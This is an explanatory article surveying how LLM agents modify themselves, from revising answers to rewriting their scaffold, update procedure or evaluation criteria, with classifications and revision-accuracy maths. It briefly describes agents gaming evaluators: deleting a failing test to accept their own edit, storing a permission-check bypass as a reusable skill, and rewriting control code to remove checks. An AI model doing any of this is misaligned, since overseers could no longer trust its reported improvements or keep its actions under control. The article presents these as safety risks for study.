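# Levels of self-modification in LLM agents, from revising answers to revising the evaluation criteria

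## The parts of an agent that can change

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and picks the next action. Some agents may also revise an answer before submitting it, supply data for retraining their own model, edit the instructions and code around the model, change the procedure that produces such edits, or change the standard for judging them. Researchers use "self-improvement", "self-evolution" and "self-modification" more or less interchangeably. "Self-modification" is the safest term because it doesn't imply that a change is an improvement.

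Researchers proposed self-improving machines decades before language models existed. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 of machines that would design more capable successors. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected future reward. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Schmidhuber, argues that language models removed a practical obstacle. Older systems had to search for useful changes among assembly-like instructions or raw network weights. An LLM agent's instructions, notes and tools are mostly plain text and ordinary code, which a language model can read and edit.

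### Weights, scaffold, update procedure, criterion

A language model is a neural network that takes text and produces a continuation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on its own it keeps nothing from one call to the next. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) classify a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once without them.

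The scaffold, which many papers call the "harness", is everything around the model that makes it an agent. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, an agent at time t is a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold has four components: prompts (standing instructions that accompany every task), memory, tools, and control logic (the code that routes and schedules the model's calls and enforces limits on its actions). Behaviour depends on both θ and Σ, so the same weights in two different scaffolds make two different agents, and an engineer can change what an agent does without changing θ.

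The update procedure, U, takes the agent and a record of what happened when it ran, and returns the next version:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ ; experience)

Ren and colleagues give U the whole history of versions so that it can also go back to an earlier one. U can be a training algorithm, a script, or a language model instructed to edit prompts. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) calls a procedure that updates the scaffold an "evolver" and observes that developers increasingly give this job to LLM agents.

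That leaves the evaluation criterion, J, which fixes what counts as better. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, define it as an average over all the tasks the agent might meet:

J(A) = E[u(x, A(x))]

Here x is a task drawn at random, A(x) is what the agent produces for it, and u is a score between 0 and 1. The average also covers the randomness in the agent's execution, since the same agent can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. One can only estimate J from a limited number of runs.

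### The improvement loop

An agent that fixes software bugs is a concrete example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes how this works in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the codebase from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patched code should then pass both a set of tests that failed before the fix and a set that already passed.

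Improving this agent requires a feedback loop. The agent runs on a batch of bugs and leaves a log. Diagnosis uses the log to identify a likely cause of failure, for instance that the agent often edits the right file but stops before rerunning the tests. A proposal is a specific edit that should remove the cause, such as a new line in the prompt. The edited and current versions then both run on a set of bugs, and a rule determines whether to keep the edit. Gao and colleagues reduce the loop to a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that generates candidate changes and a gate that accepts or rejects them. The next proposal starts from whichever version was kept, so the damage from one wrong acceptance can carry through later rounds.

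People can fill some of these positions. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a technical report on the TaoLive digital avatar agent, describes a loop in which AI groups the failures, diagnoses them and drafts edits to the scaffold while the weights stay fixed. A developer confirms the plan, runs the evaluation, and then decides whether to promote the edit, revise it or stop. The first round raised accuracy from 82.40 to 92.13 but lowered a second measure, effectiveness, to 84.16. The second round raised accuracy to 92.55 and effectiveness to 92.75. Rounds three and four lowered one or both measures, so the team kept the version from round two. Judged by accuracy alone, the first round would have seemed to achieve nearly all of the improvement.

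The levels of self-modification differ in which part of this loop the agent can write to.

| Level | What becomes writable | What the bug-fixing agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer revision | The current answer only | It sees a test fail and rewrites its patch before submitting it. |
| Weight update | θ | It trains its model on its own successful repairs. |
| Scaffold change | Σ | It adds a standing instruction to reproduce every bug before editing any code. |
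| Change of update procedure | U | It rewrites the routine that turns failed repairs into proposed edits, so that the routine compares failures with similar successes. |
| Change of evaluation criterion | J | It stops ranking its versions by working repairs alone and also counts how easily a human can maintain the patched code. |

Each row adds one more part of the loop that the agent can edit. Real systems need not follow this order, and other classifications divide the parts differently. Agents that rewrite their scaffolds usually leave the weights frozen.

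Even an agent that revises J needs a fixed criterion while it compares two versions. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, states the general principle that any definite judgement about a modification relies on a criterion that stays stable during that judgement, even if the criterion itself changes later. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) implements this principle in software. Its agents and their evaluators evolve together, and the objective may change between epochs of the search but never within one.

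### What survives the task

While it works, an agent builds up a temporary state made up of the conversation so far, intermediate plans, and the output of its commands. Ren and colleagues write this state as X and keep it separate from θ and Σ because the agent typically discards it when the task ends. Revising an answer changes only X. After five rewrites, a patch may be far better than the first draft, but the agent itself is unchanged when it starts on the next bug.

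*SEAGym* (2026), an environment for evaluating agents that change with experience, defines a self-evolving agent as one that uses what happened in its tasks to update a lasting scaffold state and then reuses that state on later tasks. A fact such as "this project's tests need a running database" belongs to X while it is only in the current conversation, but becomes part of Σ once the agent saves it in a memory file that it will load on later tasks.

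Lasting changes also differ in duration. Chen and colleagues note that some methods adjust the weights during use but keep the adjustment only for a session, whereas scaffold changes accumulate indefinitely. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) considers agents that face a stream of different tasks with one shared scaffold, where every update made for one task applies to all later tasks. An instruction that helps with one project's bugs may therefore get in the way on another's.

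### Where the system ends

Whether a change counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Koch's rule is that the mechanism producing the change must lie inside that boundary. When a company retrains a model, the model is therefore not modifying itself, but the same weight changes count as self-modification by a larger system that includes both the model and its training pipeline. Koch adds that widening the boundary in this way changes the object under study and does not show that the original model has acquired a stronger form of self-modification.

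Ren and colleagues are more permissive and count a weight update as self-improvement when the agent's own runs generate the learning signal, even if an external optimizer applies the update. If an outside training service updates the bug-fixing agent's weights using its repair logs, the agent improves itself in their sense, but in Koch's sense only if the agent's boundary includes the training service. Either usage is acceptable, but a claim that "the agent retrained itself" is ambiguous unless its author says which parts count as the agent.

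Definitions also differ on how much people may take part. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lets human designers impose guardrails and limits on the search but requires the loop itself to run autonomously. That rules out InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned with human feedback, and it would rule out the TaoLive loop, where no edit goes live without a developer. Chen and colleagues instead distinguish three degrees of human involvement. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, the improvement signal is automatic and people audit the outcomes. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. They place nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey in the second category.

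### Criterion, evaluator and acceptance test

The term "evaluation" often covers a criterion, an evaluator and an acceptance test. The criterion J is what one wants. The evaluator is the instrument used as a proxy for it, such as a test suite. The acceptance test is the rule that turns the evaluator's scores into a decision about a proposed change. For the bug-fixing agent, the criterion might be that the software works and that the project's maintainers would accept the patch. The evaluator runs the tests on each patch. The acceptance test applies to versions of the agent, and might be to keep a new prompt if the agent repairs more of a given set of 200 bugs with it than without it. Adding a missing test improves the evaluator but doesn't change the criterion.

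An evaluator can fail to measure its criterion accurately in two ways. Gao and colleagues address one of them, sampling error. Their gate uses only the differences in score between the candidate and the current version on a limited set of tasks, so a candidate may come out ahead by luck. The simplest acceptance test, which they call greedy, keeps any candidate that scores higher on a fixed validation set, so it accepts lucky candidates along with good ones.

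The score may also measure the wrong thing, and more samples do not fix that. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) builds its analysis around this gap. It separates the intended objective J, which may be uncomputable, from a certifier V, which takes the current agent and a candidate and must always return yes or no. V thus combines the evaluator and the acceptance test. Once whatever proposes the changes can predict V's output, it can optimize for acceptance by V instead of for J.

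METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this gap for bug fixing. It asked four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a human or a machine. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had actually merged, but even after a correction for this inconsistency, they would have declined to merge roughly half of the passing AI patches. Some objections concerned style and local conventions, while more serious ones were that the patch broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback from reviewers, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The figure of one half should therefore not be applied to current systems, though it remains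 true that a patch can pass the tests without being acceptable to merge.

Tests can also be too strict. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that developers write a project's tests to validate one specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do, so the tests can fail an agent that solves the problem another way.

### Which evaluators deserve trust

Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers, such as proof checkers and type systems, as the most reliable evaluators. These are sound by construction. A proof checker does not accept an invalid proof, so a loop that relies on one can run for many rounds without accepting a false improvement. Execution-based evaluators, such as test suites, compilers and benchmarks, rank second. Their results are reliable but incomplete, because wrong code can pass every test in a suite.

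Learned judges rank lower. These include reward models, which are networks trained to score outputs, and language models instructed to grade. The survey cites about 80% agreement between such graders and human raters, along with known biases toward answers in a certain position, longer answers and the grader's own output. A judge's grades are also limited by its competence, and an agent can learn what earns high scores. The model's assessment of itself, through its stated confidence or the agreement among its repeated answers, ranks last because it is the easiest signal to game, though also the easiest to obtain. When the same weights produce and grade the work, the errors correlate, and the model tends to approve the mistakes it is prone to make.

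According to the survey, demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the evaluator ranks highest. It rightly calls this "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law", because lower-ranked evaluators are less reliable but also cover a wider range of tasks. A proof checker needs a formal statement to check, whereas a model can be used to assess anything. Comparing a loop that uses a proof checker with one that uses a learned judge therefore usually also means comparing mathematics with much less clearly defined tasks, and the pattern doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the evaluator and how much from the task.

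The order also doesn't account for whether the target is correct. A proof checker can establish that a repaired program meets its specification, but if the specification describes the wrong behaviour, the program will still have the bug despite the valid proof.

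## How the levels are drawn, and where classifications disagree

The levels, from answer revision to change of evaluation criterion, are ordered by what the agent changes. Other researchers have published similar classifications, most of them in 2026. Depending on the classification, a higher level can mean that the agent changes something deeper, that the change lasts longer, that people do less of the work, or that the evidence of improvement is stronger. An agent can therefore rank high in one classification and low in another even when everyone agrees on what it does.

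### What each classification puts in order

Koch orders systems by the depth of what they change. His model contains rules that govern behaviour, mechanisms that change the rules, and criteria for choosing among changes. In the fixed regime, a system acts without changing any of these. In the local regime, it changes low-level rules, such as a network's weights. In the structural regime, it changes control rules or the mechanisms of change, and in the evaluative regime, it changes a criterion. Answer revision belongs in the fixed regime because revising an output changes no rule, so by this definition it isn't self-modification. The structural regime covers changes to both the scaffold's control code and the update procedure.

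Koch's other axis, besides depth, is whether the system represents what it is changing and whether that representation helps bring the change about. A script that makes random edits to an agent's control code and keeps those that score higher makes a structural but blind change. An agent that reads the same code, diagnoses a fault and rewrites the faulty function makes a change of the same depth, but a reflexive one. An agent may also describe its own memory system accurately but have no way to alter it, so a fluent self-description is no evidence of deep self-modification.

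Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also order systems by target, but they divide the agent into engineering layers. Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, rank changes by how permanent they are and how much computing they require. The survey *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) bases its scale mainly on autonomy. "Recursive" in its title refers to a system that also improves its ability to improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which also covers robots, grades the evidence for claims of improvement.

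| Classification | What a higher stage means | Stages, lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| Koch | A deeper target | Fixed, local, structural, evaluative |
| Zhang and colleagues | A deeper layer of the agent | Prompt or context, memory or skill, weights, scaffold code |
| Cao and colleagues | A more permanent and more expensive change | Lessons kept in memory, fine-tuning on successful reasoning, reinforcement learning |
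| *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* | Less human work, then an editable improvement mechanism, then a wider range of tasks | Manual, assisted, programmatic, bounded recursive, general recursive |
| *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* | Stronger evidence | Task-local adaptation, persistent capability gain, inherited process revision, improver gain |

Published level numbers conflict, so it is safer to compare claims by the names of the levels. Cao and colleagues use Level 3 for reinforcement learning on the weights. In *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*, it means an agent that changes its own components while the improvement mechanism stays fixed. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, it requires evidence that a revised improver leads to better learning. In Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, Level 3 is "strong" recursive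 self-improvement, in which a system improves its underlying ability to improve. Level 1 is self-modification that need not improve anything, such as a computer virus rewriting its own code. Level 2 is "weak" recursive self-improvement, in which performance rises within a fixed algorithmic framework. Zhang and colleagues assign virtually all current LLM agents to the weak form.

### Autonomy and evidence

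*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* models its levels on the standard levels of driving automation. A manual system is fixed, and every change comes from outside. An assisted system can diagnose faults and propose modifications, but people validate and apply them. A programmatic system proposes, validates and applies changes itself, using an improvement mechanism it cannot edit. A bounded recursive system can also rewrite that mechanism, within a limited domain. A general recursive system can transfer its ability to improve across a broad range of domains.

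This scale combines three variables. From the manual level to the programmatic level, the agent takes over work from people. The step to the bounded recursive level changes what the agent can edit, and the last step widens the range of tasks. Some systems therefore have no clear place on the scale. For example, an agent that rewrites its own update procedure but needs a developer to approve each rewrite is assisted because of the approval and recursive because of what it edits.

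Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes another five-level scale, from a September 2026 preprint by researchers in China. It runs from human-led development to systems that improve how they improve themselves, so autonomy and depth again rise together. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover of responsibility and that there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. Her reading is reasonable for an autonomy scale, but people can gradually hand over work without changing what the agent may edit.

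*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* records human involvement and the evaluator's independence separately from the evidence level. Task-local adaptation is a change within a reset boundary, so it need not survive a restart. Persistent capability gain requires a benefit in later independent attempts. Inherited process revision requires that the system revise part of its own improvement process and that the revision govern later updates. Improver gain requires a controlled comparison in which the revised improver produces better subsequent learning. An agent can therefore rewrite its update procedure and use the new version for months without anyone having shown that it now improves faster.

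Evidence often falls short of even the more modest claims. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) examined evaluation protocols from seven self-improving robot systems and concluded that five did not establish improvement across tasks. The survey *Diving into Reliable Self-Evolving Agents*, announced in Tencent Hunyuan's *New Research on Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), catalogues 549 works and has a taxonomy running from L0 to L4, with a separate "reliability ladder" for trustworthy updates. Its core principle is that "no update should control the only evidence used to accept itself." An agent that deletes a failing test and then accepts its own edit because all remaining tests pass would break this rule, even if the edit changed only one line in a prompt.

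### Bounded and open-ended self-improvement

Chen and colleagues classify papers by what the system improves and who validates the improvement. They sort most of the papers into four kinds of target: behaviour during deployment (393 papers), the model's behaviour through a training phase (340), the evaluator (318) and the research process itself (139). The counts are approximate because much of the sorting was done with keyword rules and corrected by a single annotator. The deployment category includes answer revision, temporary weight changes and lasting scaffold changes, because all of these happen while the agent is in use.

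Their central distinction is between bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves itself against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also changes "the criteria or machinery of improvement" and has no fixed external standard.

This definition doesn't settle how to classify an agent that rewrites the machinery while an outside benchmark still determines which versions are kept. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, which Koch describes as structural self-modification with externally specified selection criteria. It meets the "machinery" part of the open-ended definition but not the part about the missing anchor. The anchor is the better test, because without it there is no stable basis for saying that later versions are better than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues seem to favor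 the same test, and their description of open-ended systems as closed loops that also modify their own evaluators makes the Darwin Gödel Machine bounded.

A bounded loop can be unreliable. Chen and colleagues call bounded refinement "convergent", but a fixed evaluator determines only what the loop converges toward. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that a fixed but biased evaluator can also distort which updates survive. For example, a bug-fixing agent that optimizes against an incomplete test suite is still bounded, but its fixes may be unreliable.

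"Bounded" has a second meaning in *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*, where "bounded recursive" refers to a limit on the range of tasks. An agent that revised its own evaluation criterion, but only for software repair, could be bounded in this sense and open-ended in Chen and colleagues' sense.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of their grid. Both axes take the objective as given, so a system's position does not show whether its current criterion is still the right one. The grid also does not track how a system develops over time. A system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator and later its research method occupies three unconnected cells.

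### Whether weights lie deeper than the scaffold

The most disputable step in the sequence is the one from weight update to scaffold change. Ren and colleagues describe model updates as slower and more stable than scaffold updates, which are easier to reverse. A developer can read a new line in a prompt and delete it, but a weight update is spread over a very large set of numbers that no one can read directly, and it stays with the model when the scaffold is replaced. If deeper changes are those that are harder to inspect and reverse, weight updates are deeper than scaffold changes. Cao and colleagues' ranking by permanence and cost also treats weight changes as deep, since it puts lessons in memory first and both higher stages change the weights.

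The argument for the opposite order, with control code deeper than weights, is that the code governs how the agent uses the model. It determines when the agent calls the model, which tools the model can use and which actions to block. An agent that can rewrite this code might remove a check that no change to the weights could remove, or start a training run that replaces the weights. Koch counts weights among the lowest-level rules because depth in his model depends on which component governs which, regardless of how hard each is to read. Zhang and colleagues likewise call scaffold code the most fundamental layer.

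The two rankings of engineering changes conflict less than they appear to, because Cao and colleagues have no stage at which the agent rewrites its own code, and Zhang and colleagues also put memory below weights. Much of the disagreement comes from treating the scaffold as one thing. Saving a note that a project's tests need a running database is a shallower change than a weight update by almost any measure. Rewriting the code that schedules the agent's training is deeper than a weight update in terms of control, even if a developer could undo it in minutes. A weight update therefore ranks between a change to the scaffold's notes and a change to its control code. Ranking scaffold changes as deeper than weight updates is justified for control code, but is only a convention for prompts and memory.

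### A ladder or a set of permissions

A self-modifying agent can reach one level without having reached those below it, as shown by the many agents that rewrite their scaffolds while their weights stay frozen. Instead of a single ladder, Gong and colleagues use three dimensions to describe systems: persistence (how long an update continues to have an effect), mutable scope (what the system can modify), and loop closure (how much of the loop runs without outside intervention). They state that these "need not increase together" and treat existing systems as different combinations of the three. For example, a model that trains on its own grades changes its weights, and therefore its judge, but its scaffold can stay the same.

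Several surveys classify methods without ranking them. Ren and colleagues sort methods first by whether they update the model or the scaffold, and then by the learning signal. For model updates, the signal can be the model's own examples, its own evaluations, or experience from an environment. Two agents that both retrain their models therefore fall into different groups if one learns from its own grades and the other from the results of running code. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* classifies work by what, when, how and where agents evolve. The Sico Team's *Agentic Evolution*, which covers roughly 300 papers, separates the part that changes from the pathway by which experience becomes a lasting change. It reports that failures in this process depend more on the pathway than on the part that changes. If that is right, knowing an agent's level is not enough to predict how its updates will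 go wrong.

Safety is another reason to think in terms of permissions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) separates evidence that an update is useful from authorization to reuse it more widely, and focuses on what stored information is newly allowed to do. An observation can become evidence, then an instruction, then a workflow policy and finally authority over a tool. Suppose the bug-fixing agent notices that a project's tests run only when it disables a permission check. Its scaffold could store this as a log entry recording one event or, in nearly the same words, as a standing instruction, which has far more influence because it could lead the agent to disable the check on every project.

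However, these permissions are not completely independent. Permission to change the update procedure has little effect unless the agent can also change what it updates, namely its weights or scaffold. Changes can also spread between levels. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that stores a workaround for bypassing permissions as a reusable skill, scores well with it and uses it in later workflows. A model that trains on those workflows may learn the shortcut, carrying a change that began in the scaffold into the weights.

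Koch also argues for keeping some notion of depth, because the higher the target of a modification, the further its effects can extend into later modifications. A bad change to a local rule can damage one skill, but a bad change to the mechanism that revises rules can damage the system's ability to notice and correct later mistakes. He concedes that arranging the rules in a line is an idealization, since real architectures may be distributed or only partly ordered. A list of permissions therefore describes a system more accurately than its level, which is shorthand for the most consequential item on the list.

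### Placing a system

A workable rule is to classify a system by the deepest component in which it makes a lasting change. Applying it requires stating which components count as the system, then looking for changes that the system's own operation produced and that remain after the task ends. A system that has revised its output but kept no changes belongs at answer revision. Write access alone doesn't determine the level, so an agent that could edit its update procedure but has only ever edited its prompts belongs at scaffold change. For a system that both retrains its model and saves notes, naming both changes is more informative than arguing over which is deeper.

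A system's classification can depend on where its boundary is drawn. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also improve its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in real-world settings. That standard implies a boundary that includes computers and physical tests. A coding agent with a fixed model on a fixed machine fails this standard, but it can still change its own update procedure within a narrower boundary.

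Classifications disagree about Reflexion, an agent that writes a note about a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. Chen and colleagues list it under output refinement, Zhang and colleagues under the prompt layer, and Gong and colleagues under persistent agent state. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) helps to explain the disagreement by separating generating a candidate change from deciding to keep it persistently. Reflexion's notes are candidate changes. The mechanism that writes them doesn't determine how long the system keeps them, and the classification depends heavily on that.

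Reflexion belongs at answer revision if the program uses its notes only to retry the same problem and then discards them, but it changes the scaffold if the program saves the notes and loads them for other problems. Cao and colleagues describe lessons that are saved and reused in this way. A component called the reflector diagnoses a failure and writes a lesson, which the agent retrieves from long-term memory when it meets a similar task.

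*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* is stricter and excludes agents that append every interaction to memory without selection, which it calls undirected accumulation. Under the placement rule, such an agent still changes its scaffold if the saved material affects later tasks. The exclusion is useful for deciding whether to call the agent self-evolving, but it doesn't affect which part has changed.

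A coding agent is harder to classify when it uses the same program to repair other people's software and to edit its own source code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, discussed by Gong and colleagues, describes a system that revises the code coordinating its work, and reports better benchmark results. Gong and colleagues count this as persistent modification, but they think whether it is also recursive depends on how the edits affect later update procedures.

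One could argue that every edit to such an agent changes the improver. A faster file search helps it find bugs both in a customer's project and in itself. Similarly, if one model both repairs software and proposes edits, training its weights on repairs may also change its proposals. On this reading, nearly every agent that proposes its own changes would belong at change of update procedure, and the level would no longer distinguish these agents from one another.

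*Who Improves the Robot?* uses a narrower condition, under which a "meta-level" update must alter the improvement mechanism itself, for instance its update rule, training configuration or curriculum, and the system must retain the alteration for subsequent improvement. Running the mechanism does not count as changing it, even when the run updates some of the components that improvement uses. By this condition, the faster file search is a scaffold change, although self-editing benefits from it. If the agent rewrites the routine that selects which failures to study, and the next round uses the new routine, it has changed its update procedure. In the paper's definition, a meta-level update may also alter the objective or the selection criterion. A change of evaluation criterion deserves its own level, though, because it raises the additional problem of judging a new criterion by the old one.

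The agent's level therefore depends on which edits it has kept, which can be checked in its version history. It also depends on what counts as part of the agent. If an outside script chooses which version runs next and an outside benchmark scores it, the agent may be able to change how it proposes edits but not how they are accepted.

Koch suggests an experimental test for doubtful cases. A local modification should change what a system has learned but leave how it learns relatively stable, whereas a structural one should change how it learns across several tasks. For the coding agent, an experimenter could give the old and new improvers the same starting scaffold and the same failures, then compare the edits they propose. A faster file search could also lead to different edits, so the test is not decisive and someone still has to read the code that changed. Different edits may not be better,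 so a claim of improver gain would require measuring how much each improver's edits help on later tasks.

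## Revising answers within a task

In answer revision, the agent reviews its draft before submitting, collects any available feedback and writes another draft. Its weights and scaffold stay the same. Most later work has followed the pattern of two methods from March 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion.

### Generate, criticise, revise

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) uses a single model with three prompts. The model uses the first to write a draft. The second contains the task and the draft, and the model responds with feedback, which should identify a specific fault and propose a fix. The model uses the third to write a new draft based on the feedback. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The process ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. In one example,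 the draft is a function that uses a loop to add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. In its feedback, the model notes that the loop is slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which it uses in the next draft.

Across seven tasks, the revised outputs scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than outputs the same models wrote in one step. That average combines solve rates with head-to-head preference rates, so it doesn't measure a gain in accuracy. GPT-4's revised dialogue responses were preferred to its unrevised ones in 74.6% of comparisons, but its solve rate on grade-school maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small maths gain to the feedback step, because ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths problems. The gain grew to 5% or more when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong. Feedback also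 mattered on tasks with no single right answer, such as rewriting texts to reverse their sentiment, where ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

### Attempt, feedback, reflection, retry

Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) suits tasks that an agent can attempt more than once. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. The evaluator can be a set of tests, a hand-written rule or another model call. After a failure, a further model call reads the record of the attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which the actor receives on its next try. The agent keeps only the last one to three reflections.

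In one simulated household, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug first, then failed to use the lamp. In its reflection, the agent planned to go to the lamp before looking for the mug, and its second attempt succeeded. Over repeated trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 such tasks. A simple rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions.

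For programming, the agent wrote its own tests. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 80% to 91%. Shinn and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed on 50 hard problems in the Rust language. The full method solved 68% and the unassisted model 60%. Without tests, the agent solved only 52%, because it could not tell when its program was already correct and went on to make harmful edits. With tests but no written reflection, it solved 60%, the same as the unassisted model. Each 8-point difference is four problems, so the experiment is better evidence of how the loop fails than of how large the effects are.

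On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1%. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent stopped revising once a program passed, so it submitted these wrong programs.

### When revision raises accuracy

Suppose that a fraction p of first answers is right. Revision spoils a fraction b of the right answers and repairs a fraction c of the wrong ones. The answers that are right afterwards are the right ones that survived, p(1−b), plus the wrong ones that revision repaired, (1−p)c:

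p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

Subtracting p gives the change in accuracy, (1−p)c − pb. Revision therefore helps only when c is greater than b × p/(1−p).

Suppose 80 of 100 answers start out right (p = 0.8), and revision spoils 10% of the right answers (b = 0.1) and repairs 30% of the wrong ones (c = 0.3). Revision then spoils 8 answers and repairs 6, so accuracy falls to 0.78. The repair rate is three times the spoiling rate, but there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so c would have to exceed 0.4 for revision to raise accuracy. If b were 0, revision would still repair 6 answers but spoil none, and accuracy would rise to 0.86.

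Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this relation is exact as long as the same tasks are scored by the same rule before and after revision. The multiplier p/(1−p) is 3 when the model starts at 75% accuracy and 19 when it starts at 95%. At 95%, a reviser that spoils more than about 5% of the right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. A stronger model therefore needs a much better reviser than a weak one to benefit from revision.

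Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates for 29 open-weight models that revised their answers without any new evidence. The tasks were GSM8K (grade-school maths), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations). These are four of the results:

| Model and task | Right before (p) | Spoiled (b) | Repaired (c) | Right after (p′) |
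|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 86.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | 71.5% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it started with many right answers and few errors. The smaller model's starting score is surprisingly low for grade-school maths. Zhang warns that the way a script extracts answers can change the measured rates, so some of these corrections may be answers that the script failed to extract the first time.

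The formula also describes repeated revision. If b and c stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches c/(b+c), which *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives for a single question in different notation. In the example above, accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.78 to 0.768 and continues toward the limit of 0.75. A model with the same rates that started at 0.60 would improve toward that limit. Constant rates are a strong assumption, because the errors left after one round are probably harder to fix. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy over five rounds of revision was mostly flat after the first.

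### Revision without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested "intrinsic" self-correction, in which the model revises its answer using only its own judgement. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where the wrong options often look plausible enough to switch to.

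Earlier papers had reported gains because their loops used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Reflexion's question-answering experiments, for example, compared each attempt with the reference answer. Such a loop never revises a right answer, so b is zero. When GPT-4's revision loop also used the correct answers, its accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%. Reitich infers how many answers changed on the 200 problems in that sample. GPT-4 initially got 9 wrong and had 8 fewer right answers after unaided revision, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers. When the loop used the correct answers, GPT-4 repaired exactly 4 wrong answers and spoiled none.

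Huang and colleagues also argued that two kinds of comparison were unfair. First, debate between copies of a model should be compared with methods that use the same number of responses. On GSM8K, debate reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Second, in a Self-Refine task that required writing text with a long list of concepts, the feedback prompt explained the requirements better than the initial prompt did. When the initial prompt was equally clear, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

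*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) measured how much text models change when they repeatedly revise their own outputs. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash criticised and rewrote their outputs ten times, in 144 sequences covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Half of the sequences included one outside check, such as a calculation, in the third round. Without a check, the amount of text changed per round ("informational change", measured by edit distance) fell by 55% between the early and late rounds, ranging from 37% for Gemini to 84% for Claude. In the sequences with a check, informational change rebounded by 28% after it.

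A low edit distance can mean that a model is stuck or that it has finished, since a correct answer should stop changing too. DeVilling partly addresses this by reporting that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly without checks. The rebound is weaker evidence because any new material in the prompt would change the text, even if it didn't make the answer more accurate. DeVilling also concludes that the effect is a structural limit of such models, but an experiment on three small models is not nearly enough to show that.

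### Newer models and checkable tasks

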